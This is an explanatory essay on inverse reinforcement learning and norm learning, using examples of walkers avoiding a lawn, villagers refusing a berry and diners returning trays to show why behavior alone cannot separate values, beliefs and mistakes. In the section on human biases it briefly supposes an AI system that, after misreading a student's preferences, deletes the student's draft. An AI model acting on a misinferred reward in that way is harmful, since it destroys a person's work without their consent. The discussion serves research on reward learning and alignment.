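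The table gives each walker's expected loss from crossing. Before subtracting that loss, crossing is worth 2 more than going around, so a walker will cross when the expected loss is below 2.

| What the walker minds | In the town as observed | With no warden | If the next period counts for only 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the fine | 5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Getting caught | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Treading on the grass | 5 | 5 | 5 |

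No amount of observing the town as it is can distinguish the three rows. Removing the warden reveals who cared only about being caught or fined. Observing people who care little about the future, such as a traveler leaving tomorrow, distinguishes embarrassment from payment.

### What each kind of data leaves open

For a range of data sources, Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose.

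| What the observer has | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The policy of someone who lapses in the standard way | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Trips made by such a person | The same, and the reward for anything that cannot be reached |
| Trips made by someone who never lapses | Much more, including most of what concerns places the person could reach but never visits |
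| Error-prone comparisons between whole trips | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting point, and anything that cannot be reached |
| Error-prone comparisons between parts of trips | Only the reward for steps that are impossible |

The last row leaves so little open because people can compare single steps. Someone who fears the fine and someone who reveres the ground may behave identically, but they will give different answers when asked whether crossing without getting caught is worse than walking the same distance on the path. However, the result depends heavily on people's errors following the assumed curve exactly. Skalse and colleagues note the odd consequence that error-free comparisons contain less information than error-prone ones, because they show only which option is better, not by how much.

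How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for. Suppose a system will act in the same town, under the same dynamics, and will discount future rewards at the same rate. Skalse and Abate show that, in this case, if a person's lapses follow the standard model, every reward compatible with that person's policy ranks all possible policies in the same order. The system would therefore rank policies correctly even if its learned reward treated the lawn as sacred when people only fear the fine.

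Their results on transfer are much less encouraging. If the dynamics change at all, or if the discount factor changes in any world where actions make a difference, the data no longer guarantee even that optimizing the learned reward will lead to the right actions. Two rewards that both fit the data can be as far apart as possible in the new environment, however small the change.

This sounds worse than it is for small changes, because the theorems put no limit on the size of rewards. Suppose the warden begins to catch 26 crossings in 100 instead of 25. To tempt people onto the grass, this would have to lower the cost of crossing from 5 to 2, which would mean that they value getting caught at 220, or 55 trips to the shop, and getting away with it at -80. Those values fit the old data perfectly, but no sensible observer would take them seriously. If the warden leaves altogether, though, the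 top and bottom rows of the first table lead to different behavior, and both describe ordinary human attitudes.

Demonstrations from only one environment don't fully determine the reward, so researchers have to add something beyond the data. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) carries rewards from one environment to another with different dynamics or discounting. The paper states that the reward is defined only after choosing a normalization, a convention such as fixing the average reward of a reference policy in each state. Its method usefully reduces the statistical error in using that reward, but a convention chosen for convenience provides no evidence about whether walkers stay off the grass to protect it or to avoid a fine.

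### Watching the same people in a different world

Observing the same people under other conditions can remove some of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds. Representational ambiguity arises because some changes to the rewards never affect behavior, such as adding the same amount to every state's reward or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. Experimental ambiguity remains because nobody has yet tried a situation that would distinguish between the possible rewards, and an observer who can change the environment can remove it.

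In one of their examples, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is mildly rewarding too and the agent passes through it when that doesn't lengthen the route. Moving the walls shows which is right. When x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding and gives an idea of how much less it is worth than x.

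They prove that if an observer can impose any dynamics, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. For every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent. They also simulated a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. Even the best of many attempts to learn these values from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

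Few observers can change a person's surroundings at will. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a less demanding setting, in which a system acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person's reward has a part that the system knows, such as getting the car parked, and a hidden part that is the same in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. If the system does noticeably worse than the person would have liked, the person demonstrates the right behavior.

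If the system can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden part of the reward by halving its uncertainty with each demonstration. For the lawn, it would offer people money to stand on the grass, see who accepts, and then raise or lower the offer. Ten demonstrations would narrow a range from -1 to 1 down to about 0.002. If someone else chooses the tasks, even someone trying to make trouble, the system may never identify the reward, but it will make a limited number of mistakes. That limit grows roughly with the square of the number of states and doesn't depend on the number of tasks. For example, a system that gets the same task every day needs only one demonstration to copy.

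Cao and colleagues show that if two people have different discount factors or face different dynamics, their policies together can either determine a shared reward up to a constant or show that no single reward fits both. The two environments must differ enough to separate present from future rewards, a condition the paper states as a set of linear equations. In practice, when the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward. If a warden's catch rate is 25 percent in one town and 26 percent in another, observing the second town adds little.

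This result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's more pessimistic one, because the two concern different problems. Part of the difference is that Cao and colleagues use two sets of observations, while Skalse and Abate use one. Cao and colleagues also let the reward depend only on the state and the action, and assume that it stays the same when the dynamics change. That assumption fails for someone who minds getting caught if the model has no separate state for it, because the average reward for crossing then falls as the warden becomes more diligent. The observer may find that no reward fits both towns. An observer who thinks to add "caught" to the list of states can fix the model.

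### Choosing where to look

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which of the available environment dynamics to observe when demonstrations are hard to collect. Their learner first goes through the dynamics in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then selects the demonstrations that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. They prove that after the initial pass, the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics there are.

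They tested it on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different worth. A version that skipped the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off every goal but leave room to move, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable squares is better than any other. A visitor to the town could learn something similar on a day when the shop is closed. If people are then as likely to walk on the path as anywhere else, the path probably has no attraction of its own.

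In a separate test on randomly generated environments, the learner was tested on 1,000 sets of dynamics it had never seen. When its training environments varied widely, its worst loss was about a third lower than that of a learner that took those environments in turn, and about half that of a learner trained in only one environment.

The demonstrators in these experiments were programs that followed the assumed model of choice exactly. The guarantees also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's tendency to lapse is known. Villin and colleagues show that small departures from the assumed model do only limited harm, but people depart from it more systematically, because they hold false beliefs and make predictable mistakes. Even with a perfect demonstrator, more demonstrations can't remove all the possible error in a new environment, because some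 of it comes from aspects of the reward that the available environments don't reveal.

### New arrangements and new kinds of thing

Amin and colleagues argue that once a learner knows a reward up to an added constant, whatever remains open is "of no real consequence". This is a theorem in their setting. Two rewards lead to the same best behavior in every task if and only if they differ by a constant, so a learner who knows the reward up to a constant will act correctly in all of them. The tasks can differ in what each action leads to, but they must all have the same states, actions and discount factor.

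So far, every piece of ground in town has been either both green and alive or neither. One reward subtracts 5 for treading on living plants, and another subtracts 5 for treading on anything that looks like a lawn. These rewards are identical everywhere people can go, so we can never tell them apart by rearranging the paths, changing the patrols or paying people to stand on the grass. Now suppose the town lays artificial turf beside the shop. The rewards differ by 5 there, so someone who cares about plants will cross the turf, for a gain of 3, while someone who cares about lawns will go around.

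The observer has learned only that the weights on "alive" and "looks like a lawn" add up to -5. They could be -5 and 0, or 0 and -5, or -8 and 3, in which case people would go out of their way to walk on artificial turf. What the system does when it reaches the turf will depend on the features its designers chose and on how it chooses among rewards that fit equally well. Skalse and colleagues similarly say that when two environments have very different reachable states, there are no guarantees and the result depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases.

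Adding 10 to every state's reward changes nothing as long as the list of states is complete. But suppose a designer later adds turf and gives it a reward of 0, meaning "neutral". If the other states' rewards average 10 instead of 0, turf will be very bad by comparison.

One could defend the claim by putting turf on the list from the start. The theorem would then cover turf too, but the reward for turf would remain undetermined until the learner saw what people do when turf is an option. The limit is therefore less in what behavior can reveal than in what anyone has thought to test. A visitor who wonders about turf can lay some down and watch what people do. But nobody can test every new kind of thing in advance, and a system may encounter one before its designers have imagined it.

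The same goes for the founder's grave. A lawn with a grave and a lawn without one are different states, and nobody has observed how people behave in the second. Offering people money to stand on the grass would measure how strongly they object, but not whether they object for the sake of a god or the founder.

Better experiments on walkers would not remove a further limit, which is that IRL recovers only the demonstrator's motive. Suppose a visitor establishes beyond doubt that people avoid the grass because they hate paying the fine of 25. This fully describes the walkers' reward but leaves out the council's reason for imposing the fine. When the turf arrives, the visitor can predict that people will cross it unless the fine applies there. Whether the fine ought to apply depends on the norm's rationale, meaning what the town thinks the fine is for, and the walkers may have no opinion on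 that.

### Altruism in two kitchens

In a 2025 *PLoS ONE* study, Nigini Oliveira and colleagues at the University of Washington tried IRL on a value that real people hold. They recruited 190 adults who identified as white and 110 who identified as Latino to play a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players make and deliver onion soup. Each participant could see a second kitchen, where another player had to walk farther to do the same job and asked for help. Participants didn't know that this player was a bot. They could give it onions, but then they would deliver less soup themselves.

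On average, the Latino participants gave more help. The researchers used IRL to train one artificial agent on each group's play, and the agent trained on the Latino group's play gave away more onions. In a new task, where each agent could donate some of its money to someone in need, that agent again gave more.

This result supports using IRL to learn how much a group gives. It also partly answers the difficulty with turf, because the agents went from onions to money, which was not in their training. A reward can only carry over in this way if its terms apply to both, such as what the giver loses and what the recipient gains. The researchers choose those terms. If they include the recipient's gain but not the recipient's opinion of the giver, the learned reward will represent the giving as concern for the recipient, whatever the participants' reasons were.

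Sympathy and concern for reputation would very probably have produced the same data in the kitchen game. A participant who felt sorry for the struggling player would hand over onions, and so would one who didn't want to look mean to the researchers or to a stranger who had just asked. A third might have been following a rule that one should help when asked. All three would give up soup in the same situations, and a group average could hide any mixture of these motives.

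The donation task doesn't settle what the participants' reasons were either. It tested what the agents would do with the reward they had learned, so their generosity is evidence that the reward carries over to decisions about money. Sympathy and a wish to look generous are also both reasons to give to someone in need.

To separate sympathy from concern for reputation, the researchers could change the kitchen so that participants can leave onions for the other player to find without knowing that anyone helped. Sympathetic people should still give, while people who care only about their reputation should stop. It would be equally useful to let the other player see the offer but never receive the onions. If participants know this and still make the offer, giving up just as much, sympathy is a poor explanation. An agent trained on both versions could learn how much weight people give each motive,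 provided its designers had given it a way to represent whether participants are seen.

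## Can behavior separate values from beliefs and mistakes?

The theorems about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) mostly assume that the demonstrator knows how the world works and, apart from random lapses, chooses well. Under that assumption, an observer can count how many crossings the warden catches and assume that the walkers expect the same rate. But a walker who is new in town may think that the warden catches everyone. Many norms rest on beliefs, such as the belief that a food is poisonous, so an observer who can't distinguish people's beliefs from their values misses part of the reason for the norm.

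Suppose the people of a village avoid a red berry that grows beside the road. They would all enjoy its taste, which is worth 1 to them. One group believes the berry has a 0.9 chance of causing a stomachache, a loss of 10. A second group thinks the berry is probably harmless but has a 0.09 chance of causing a month of fever, a loss of 100. The expected harm is 9 for both groups, because 0.9 × 10 = 0.09 × 100. A third group is sure the berry is harmless but considers eating it wrong, and minds that as much as a loss of 9. Eating the berry is therefore worth 1 − 9 = −8 to everyone. All three groups avoid it, and they lapse equally often if the chance of a lapse depends only on this value, as standard models assume.

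Then a chemist convinces the village that only one berry in fifty makes people ill. The table gives each group's expected loss from eating a berry. People will eat it if the loss is below 1.

| | Before the chemist comes | If 1 berry in 50 is harmful | If no berry is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong belief, weak aversion to the illness | 9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Weak belief, strong aversion to the illness | 9 | 2 | 0 |
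| Eating it is wrong in itself | 9 | 9 | 9 |

After the chemist's report, the first group starts eating berries and the other two don't. If further tests find no poison at all, only the third group still refuses them. A system that had learned only that a berry is worth -8 would keep refusing berries on behalf of all three groups.

The expected loss from crossing the lawn also depended on both the chance of a fine and its size, but the observer could learn that chance by counting how often people who crossed were fined. Counting sick villagers would show how dangerous the berry is, but it wouldn't show how dangerous the villagers think it is.

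Economists have the same difficulty in dynamic discrete choice, the study of people's decisions over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together. In an example with five states and three actions, a policy has ten independent numbers, and Rawat and Rust count 86 unknowns behind them: the discount factor, ten rewards (with one per state as a reference point) and 75 probabilities that the person may assign to what happens next. Only 60 of those probabilities are free, because the probabilities for each state and action must add up to one, but that still leaves 71 unknowns, far more than ten numbers can determine.

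The usual remedy is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which researchers can estimate from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If the berry is in fact harmless, the assumption implies that the villagers know this and refuse it because they object to eating it. The observer then has to put the whole village in the bottom row of the table, mistaking any false beliefs about the berry for tastes. IRL methods that never estimate the probabilities have the same problem, because they learn from records of what followed each action and so assume that people expected what usually followed.

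*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of ambiguity from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world, and examines which actions the agent might still take once conditions change. Someone who has only seen villagers refuse the berry can't tell whether they will eat it the day after the chemist's report.

Beliefs also determine what people value as a means. If villagers boil their water because they think it prevents illness, a system that treated boiling as an end in itself would keep burning fuel after a clean new well made boiling unnecessary. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for a simple example that a standard reward-learning algorithm can produce a severely misaligned policy even if it conflates means and ends only slightly.

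### Any behavior fits any values

False beliefs are only one reason why people fail to get what they want. They also forget, miscalculate and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put all of this into what they call a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy:

planner(reward function) = policy

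An observer sees only the policy and has to infer the other two. To isolate this task, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every state, so further watching adds nothing.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return the policy whatever reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Here are some of the pairs of planner and reward function that fit people who walk around the lawn.

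| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses well, with ordinary human lapses | Treading on the grass is bad |
| Chooses as badly as the first planner chooses well | Treading on the grass is good |
| Returns the detour for every reward function | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the walker in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 for whatever the walker in fact does, 0 for anything else |

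The second pair comes from negating both parts of the first. The negated planner does with any reward function what the original would do with its opposite, so the two negations cancel and the policy stays the same. A system that settled on this pair and competently served the values it had inferred would tread on as much grass as possible. A cautious policy can't rule out a large loss either. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the system follows, some reward function that fits the data makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

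Amin and Singh could remove much of the ambiguity in their setting by changing the environment, but they assumed that people choose the best action in each one. Without that assumption, new environments don't help to separate values from mistakes. If roadworks block the path, people who hate walking on the grass stay home because crossing it would be worse. People who love walking on the grass but always pick the worst option also stay home, because crossing it would be better. The two groups would also behave identically after any other change, such as a new layout, a fine or a bribe.

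Opposite rewards can also fit the same behavior in people who are more believable than these perverse walkers. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the two compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and judge from the odds that Bob's hand is almost certainly weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but calling makes sense under both because Alice's belief about Bob's hand also differs.

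Armstrong and Mindermann agree that watching Alice play when she knew Bob's cards would help, but they point out that interpreting her play this way already assumes a great deal about how people work.

### Why simplicity does not help

The visitor at the lawn could dismiss Goodman's odd rule about the year 2030 by giving it a tiny prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not give us similar grounds to dismiss the perverse planner. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

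If a planner and reward function fit a policy, running the planner on the reward function produces that policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three pairs in the table consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The perverse pair has only two more minus signs than the sensible one. These results hold in any programming language that can express such operations briefly.

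Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the last three, because it has to specify where people go wrong and by how much. Anchoring, for example, is a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, affects what people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their arguments are informal, and the conjecture could be wrong. But even if psychologists found a very simple theory of human error, the sensible pair could at best be as simple as the others, and simplicity would still not distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

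So an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior. The observer can't get this belief from observation alone. People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

People don't share all their assumptions about why others act as they do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. An emic account of a group's norms, which describes them in the group's own terms, should therefore include what the group counts as a mistake. For example, a villager who refuses a berry because it has a one-in-fifty chance of causing fever may seem timid to a chemist but sensible to the neighbors.

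### What an observer can add

The most common assumption is that people come fairly close to choosing what is best for them. This excludes the perverse planner, but it doesn't specify which way people err. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias may be worse. An observer who thinks the student overvalues immediate pleasures would conclude that the student enjoys the long nights of writing, and an AI system trying to help on that basis might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

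*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes less about the demonstrator, who is still learning and only approaches good choices over time. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inference and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This approach suits newcomers to a town, whose early breaches may reflect ignorance of a norm rather than dislike of it. In the berry village, however, nobody will learn anything about the berry as long as nobody eats it, so the approach doesn't fit.

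Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds, including one that saw only nearby rewards and one that underestimated its risk of slipping. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption alone doesn't rule out the perverse planner, which is perverse in every task, so they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some tasks. When some rewards are known, a neural network can learn how the demonstrator turns rewards into behavior, and the observer can then use the network to infer the rewards in other tasks.

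Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network outweighed this gain. Better networks than those of 2019 might change that, but they still wouldn't supply the known rewards, which are much harder to specify for a village honoring its ancestors than for someone playing a game with a score.

Professional tennis is a game of that kind. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. This let them infer the servers' beliefs about their chances from the direction of the serves, and they attributed the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on whether people choose badly because of such beliefs or because they can't work out the best action.

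In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) generalize this approach. The researcher assumes part of the account, such as what a doctor ought to aim for, and infers the rest, such as how optimistic the doctor seems. They accept that some assumption is necessary to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but the researcher need not assume perfect rationality. They present the inferred account as an "as-if" interpretation of behavior and make no claim about what goes on in the doctor's head. That makes it an etic description, even though it uses words like "optimistic".

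In the berry village, asking the villagers would be simpler. Economists often use surveys to find out how likely people think an event is, and villagers could say how many berries in a hundred would make someone ill. Answers of 90, 9 and 0 would separate the three groups. For the first two, dividing the expected loss of 9 by the stated probability gives the loss from the illness, 10 or 100. This works only if the villagers answer sincerely and are used to thinking in such numbers.

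### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that either can happen. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. But this person departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which is unlikely to be true of a real bias.

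Under a further condition, they prove a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between real and assumed behavior

The condition, strong log-concavity, rules out, for example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when the chocolate gets even better. The constant c reflects how quickly the fit to the behavior worsens as a reward moves away from the best-fitting one. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04. Small divergences did not produce large errors in grid worlds with simulated biases or in a spacecraft-landing game with human players.

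This is encouraging for people who build better models of behavior, but it doesn't help with the berry example. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would single out one reward function, which excludes ties like the one between the three groups of villagers. Their bound also limits only the error in the reward, not the harm from acting on it somewhere new, where a small error can have large effects.

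Cruder errors in the model distort inference more. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who assumed only random lapses. The wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the biases themselves, some of which made rewards easier to infer. In one grid world, a person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the only reward within that range and doesn't notice another beyond it. An observer who assumes the person plans further ahead concludes that the other reward can't be much better.

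The observer may also be wrong about what a person could have chosen, as Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) discuss in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Suppose a shopper buys peanuts because the cashews have sold out. A robot that assumes both were available will infer that the shopper prefers peanuts. Some of these errors are fairly harmless, but in the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst for their true reward among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot updates strongly toward the opposite reward. Harris's imagined observer got the children's preference backwards in a similar way, by assuming each child could have worn two shoes.

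### Categories the demonstrator does not use

Even an observer who knows every option can infer the wrong preferences if the demonstrator sees the situation differently. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, call a person's interpretation of a task a construal, and give the example of a woman who would much rather have coffee at a bakery than at a fast food place. She can reach the bakery's courtyard only through a building that she doesn't realize is unlocked, so she settles for fast food. An observer who knows the building is unlocked infers that she prefers fast food. They likewise warn against concluding that people who don't know they are eligible for financial support aren't interested in it.

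Standard IRL calculates how probable the observed route would be under each reward function, given the true dynamics. Rane and colleagues calculate this probability for each combination of a reward function and a construal, assuming the person planned with that construal. They also bound the loss from ignoring construals by γ ÷ (1 − γ)² times the largest reward times the largest mismatch between the true and construed dynamics, where γ is the discount factor. The factor γ ÷ (1 − γ)² is 20 when γ is 0.8 and 90 when γ is 0.9, so the possible loss grows quickly when the distant future counts for more.

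The test used three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some of the blocks have notches that a walker can pass through. A simulated walker who prefers pink but overlooks the notches reaches the pink goal in one maze and settles for yellow in the other two. Standard IRL confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow. The method that included construals correctly inferred a preference for pink by comparing those two mazes with the one where the walker could reach pink without using the notches.

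In the version that Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, 70 of 100 human participants also got this case right, compared with 98 or 99 in each of three easier scenarios. Their judgments correlated at 0.97 with the method that included construals and at 0.76 with standard IRL, though a correlation across four scenarios is weak evidence. The instructions told participants that notches are hard to see and that everyone goes to their preferred color if they think it is accessible, so participants didn't have to think of the right hypothesis themselves. The program didn't have to generate it either, because Rane and colleagues had coded the possible construals by hand. They acknowledge that hand-coding wouldn't be enough in real settings, which have countless more features.

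A construal resembles an emic description because it is the demonstrator's own version of the situation. But in these mazes, the construal is just the observer's correct and complete map with details left out. Emic categories often divide the world differently from the observer's. On Truk, Fischer saw a married man living with his father, whereas Goodenough saw a man living among his mother's kin. An IRL system with a feature for "lives with his father" but none for descent through women would infer that the man values living with his father.

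Now suppose the father is widowed and moves away. The system would predict that the son will follow, but by the principles Goodenough described, the son has no reason to leave. Adding those principles to the system's list of construals would correct the prediction. A designer would first have to learn that the Trukese trace descent through women, which a record of who sleeps in which house doesn't show.

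## Do norm-learning systems learn a rule or the reason for it?

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system given observations of a household on Truk would estimate what one man values. A norm-learning system would search for a rule that all the households follow, such as one about which relatives a married couple should live near. The norm-learning system has more evidence to use, because every household provides evidence about the same rule. But such a system can usually learn only a rule, because its designers gave it no way to output a reason.

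### Rules that everyone shares

A diner in a foreign country's cafeteria carries a used tray to a rack at the far end of the room. The diner may enjoy returning trays, but a norm seems a more likely explanation. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) uses this example to introduce a model of how people infer norms from behavior. In the model, desires vary from person to person, while a norm applies to everyone present. If ten diners return their trays, an observer who thinks there is no norm has to suppose that all ten happen to want to.

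The model contains five yes-or-no facts: whether the norm exists, whether the diner wants to return the tray, whether the diner returns it, whether a bystander wants it returned, and whether the bystander objects if it stays on the table. Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans for probability estimates about trays and about littering. They used some of the estimates to set up the model and compared its conclusions with the rest. In the littering case, the model's conclusions correlated with people's judgments at 0.93. Removing the norm from the model lowered the correlation to 0.77, and removing the desires lowered it to 0.46. In the tray case, removing the norm did not change the correlation, so the evidence that people reason this way is mixed.

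In both cases, participants thought the norm less likely after seeing someone break it, but more likely again if a bystander then objected. A sanction can show that a norm exists, as the stares in the library did, but it can also be evidence of the reason for the norm. The bystander might mention that people are waiting for the table, or might object at noon but not at four o'clock, when half the tables are empty. Tan and Ong's model records only whether anyone objected, so it can infer that diners should return their trays, but not whether this is to free the tables or to save the staff work.

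The tray model also covers only one norm, which its designers described in advance. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) gave a simulated learner 68 candidate rules and had it infer which ones its neighbors followed. The agents live beside a river and eat apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. One candidate rule forbids taking apples from another agent's territory. Another requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent polluted.

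The learner has a model of what self-interested agents would do, which is to gather apples with as little effort as possible, and it searches for rules that explain why agents do something else. Suppose an apple on a neighbor's land is worth 2 more to an agent than one farther away on common land, after accounting for the walk. Under the standard assumption about lapses, an agent with no property norm would choose the distant apple about 12 percent of the time. If breaking a property norm reduces the value of the neighbor's apple by 5, that apple is worth 3 less than the distant one, and the agent chooses the distant one about 95 percent of the time. That choice is therefore eight times as likely if the norm exists. A learner that initially gave the norm a 5 percent probability would raise it to 30 percent after seeing one such choice, 77 percent after two and 96 percent after three.

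Learning this way is very fast. In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms, and after 300 steps the learner had accepted 83 percent of those norms on average. Earlier systems that learned by trial and error from sanctions needed millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the rules the learner accepted were norms the experienced agents followed, so it had accepted roughly 13 rules to get four right. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6 percent of the accepted rules were correct.

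Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan traced some of the surplus rules to side effects. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, the learner never observed anyone moving while the river was more than 55 percent polluted, and it inferred that moving at such times was forbidden. Other surplus rules overlapped with real ones. The learner assessed each rule as if it were the only one, so evidence for a rule about 30 percent pollution also counted in favor of a similar rule about 40 percent. The learner also gave too little weight to a real norm, that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. The farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the learner's confidence in the norm averaged only 0.4.

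Knowing the reasons would have prevented some of these mistakes. Someone who understood that the village wanted a clean river would not have believed that moving was banned when the river was dirty, since standing still does not clean it. Similarly, a farmer who chases a cleaner while carrying apples is evidently trying to pay the cleaner.

The learner's output, however, is a probability for each of the 68 rules. A rule can specify an action, a condition and a deadline, but not a reason. A designer could add a layer of reasons, each of which makes certain rules likely to occur together. A wish to preserve the apples, for example, would make a village likely to limit picking and clean its river, but would have little effect on its rules about property. The learner could then infer the reason from the set of rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan leave reasoning about what norms are for to future work.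 Even with this layer, the learner could choose only among reasons that the designer had listed. It might also mistake a rule's function for the villagers' rationale, since they might clean the river for the sake of a river god rather than to preserve the apples.

### What people avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes that the observer already knows people's ordinary goals, and infers what they avoid while pursuing them. In Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry's 2019 version, the system adds whichever prohibition makes the observed behavior most probable, and repeats this until further prohibitions barely raise that probability. In the example of the shop behind the lawn, crossing the grass was worth 3 and going around was worth 1. People with no other concerns would then cross about 88 percent of the time, so a hundred detours in a row would be extremely unlikely if crossing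 were allowed, but expected if it were forbidden.

The method outputs a set of forbidden places or actions, or in later versions a neural network that scores how acceptable each action is. Neither records the reason for a norm. The method also mistakes tastes for prohibitions if the observer is wrong about people's ordinary goals. People who walk around the lawn because they find the path more dignified would appear to be obeying a ban on the grass. And because a strict prohibition can't be outweighed by other goals, a system that had learned one would not cross the lawn to help a child who had fallen there. The townspeople might, depending on why they keep off it.

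### Writing the norm down

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argued in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) misses much of what people use to judge conduct. They wrote that an IRL system that had seen the right action in every state "might know what to do, but not why to do it". When someone opens a fire hydrant, for example, people want to know whether the person intended to put out a fire, and whether the aim was to save a house or to keep people safe. They also want to know what else the person could have done, and what the person would have done if there had been no fire. Someone who asks a robot why it is standing in line might want to hear that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how lines work.

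Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) also point out, in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, that a standard reward depends only on the present state and action, while many norms depend on what happened earlier. Their example is a care robot that should help a patient only if the patient's latest signal was a yes. The patient signals only occasionally, and between signals the robot's record of the present state is the same whether the last answer was yes or no, so no reward defined on that state can produce the right behavior. In each of 500 trials, the IRL system did the wrong thing on between 30 and 70 percent of steps, while a robot choosing by coin toss would have been wrong on about half.

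The obvious fix is to add the patient's last answer to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers who knew which parts of the past to record would practically know the norm already. That is a good reply for norms in general, though they concede that a neural network with memory might learn what to record. Their own method searches for a short formula in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". The formula should fit the observed behavior much better than it fits random behavior. They expected this search to succeed on the consent task in principle but to take a long time, and they didn't run it. The comparison therefore shows a weakness of standard IRL but doesn't yet show that their method works better.

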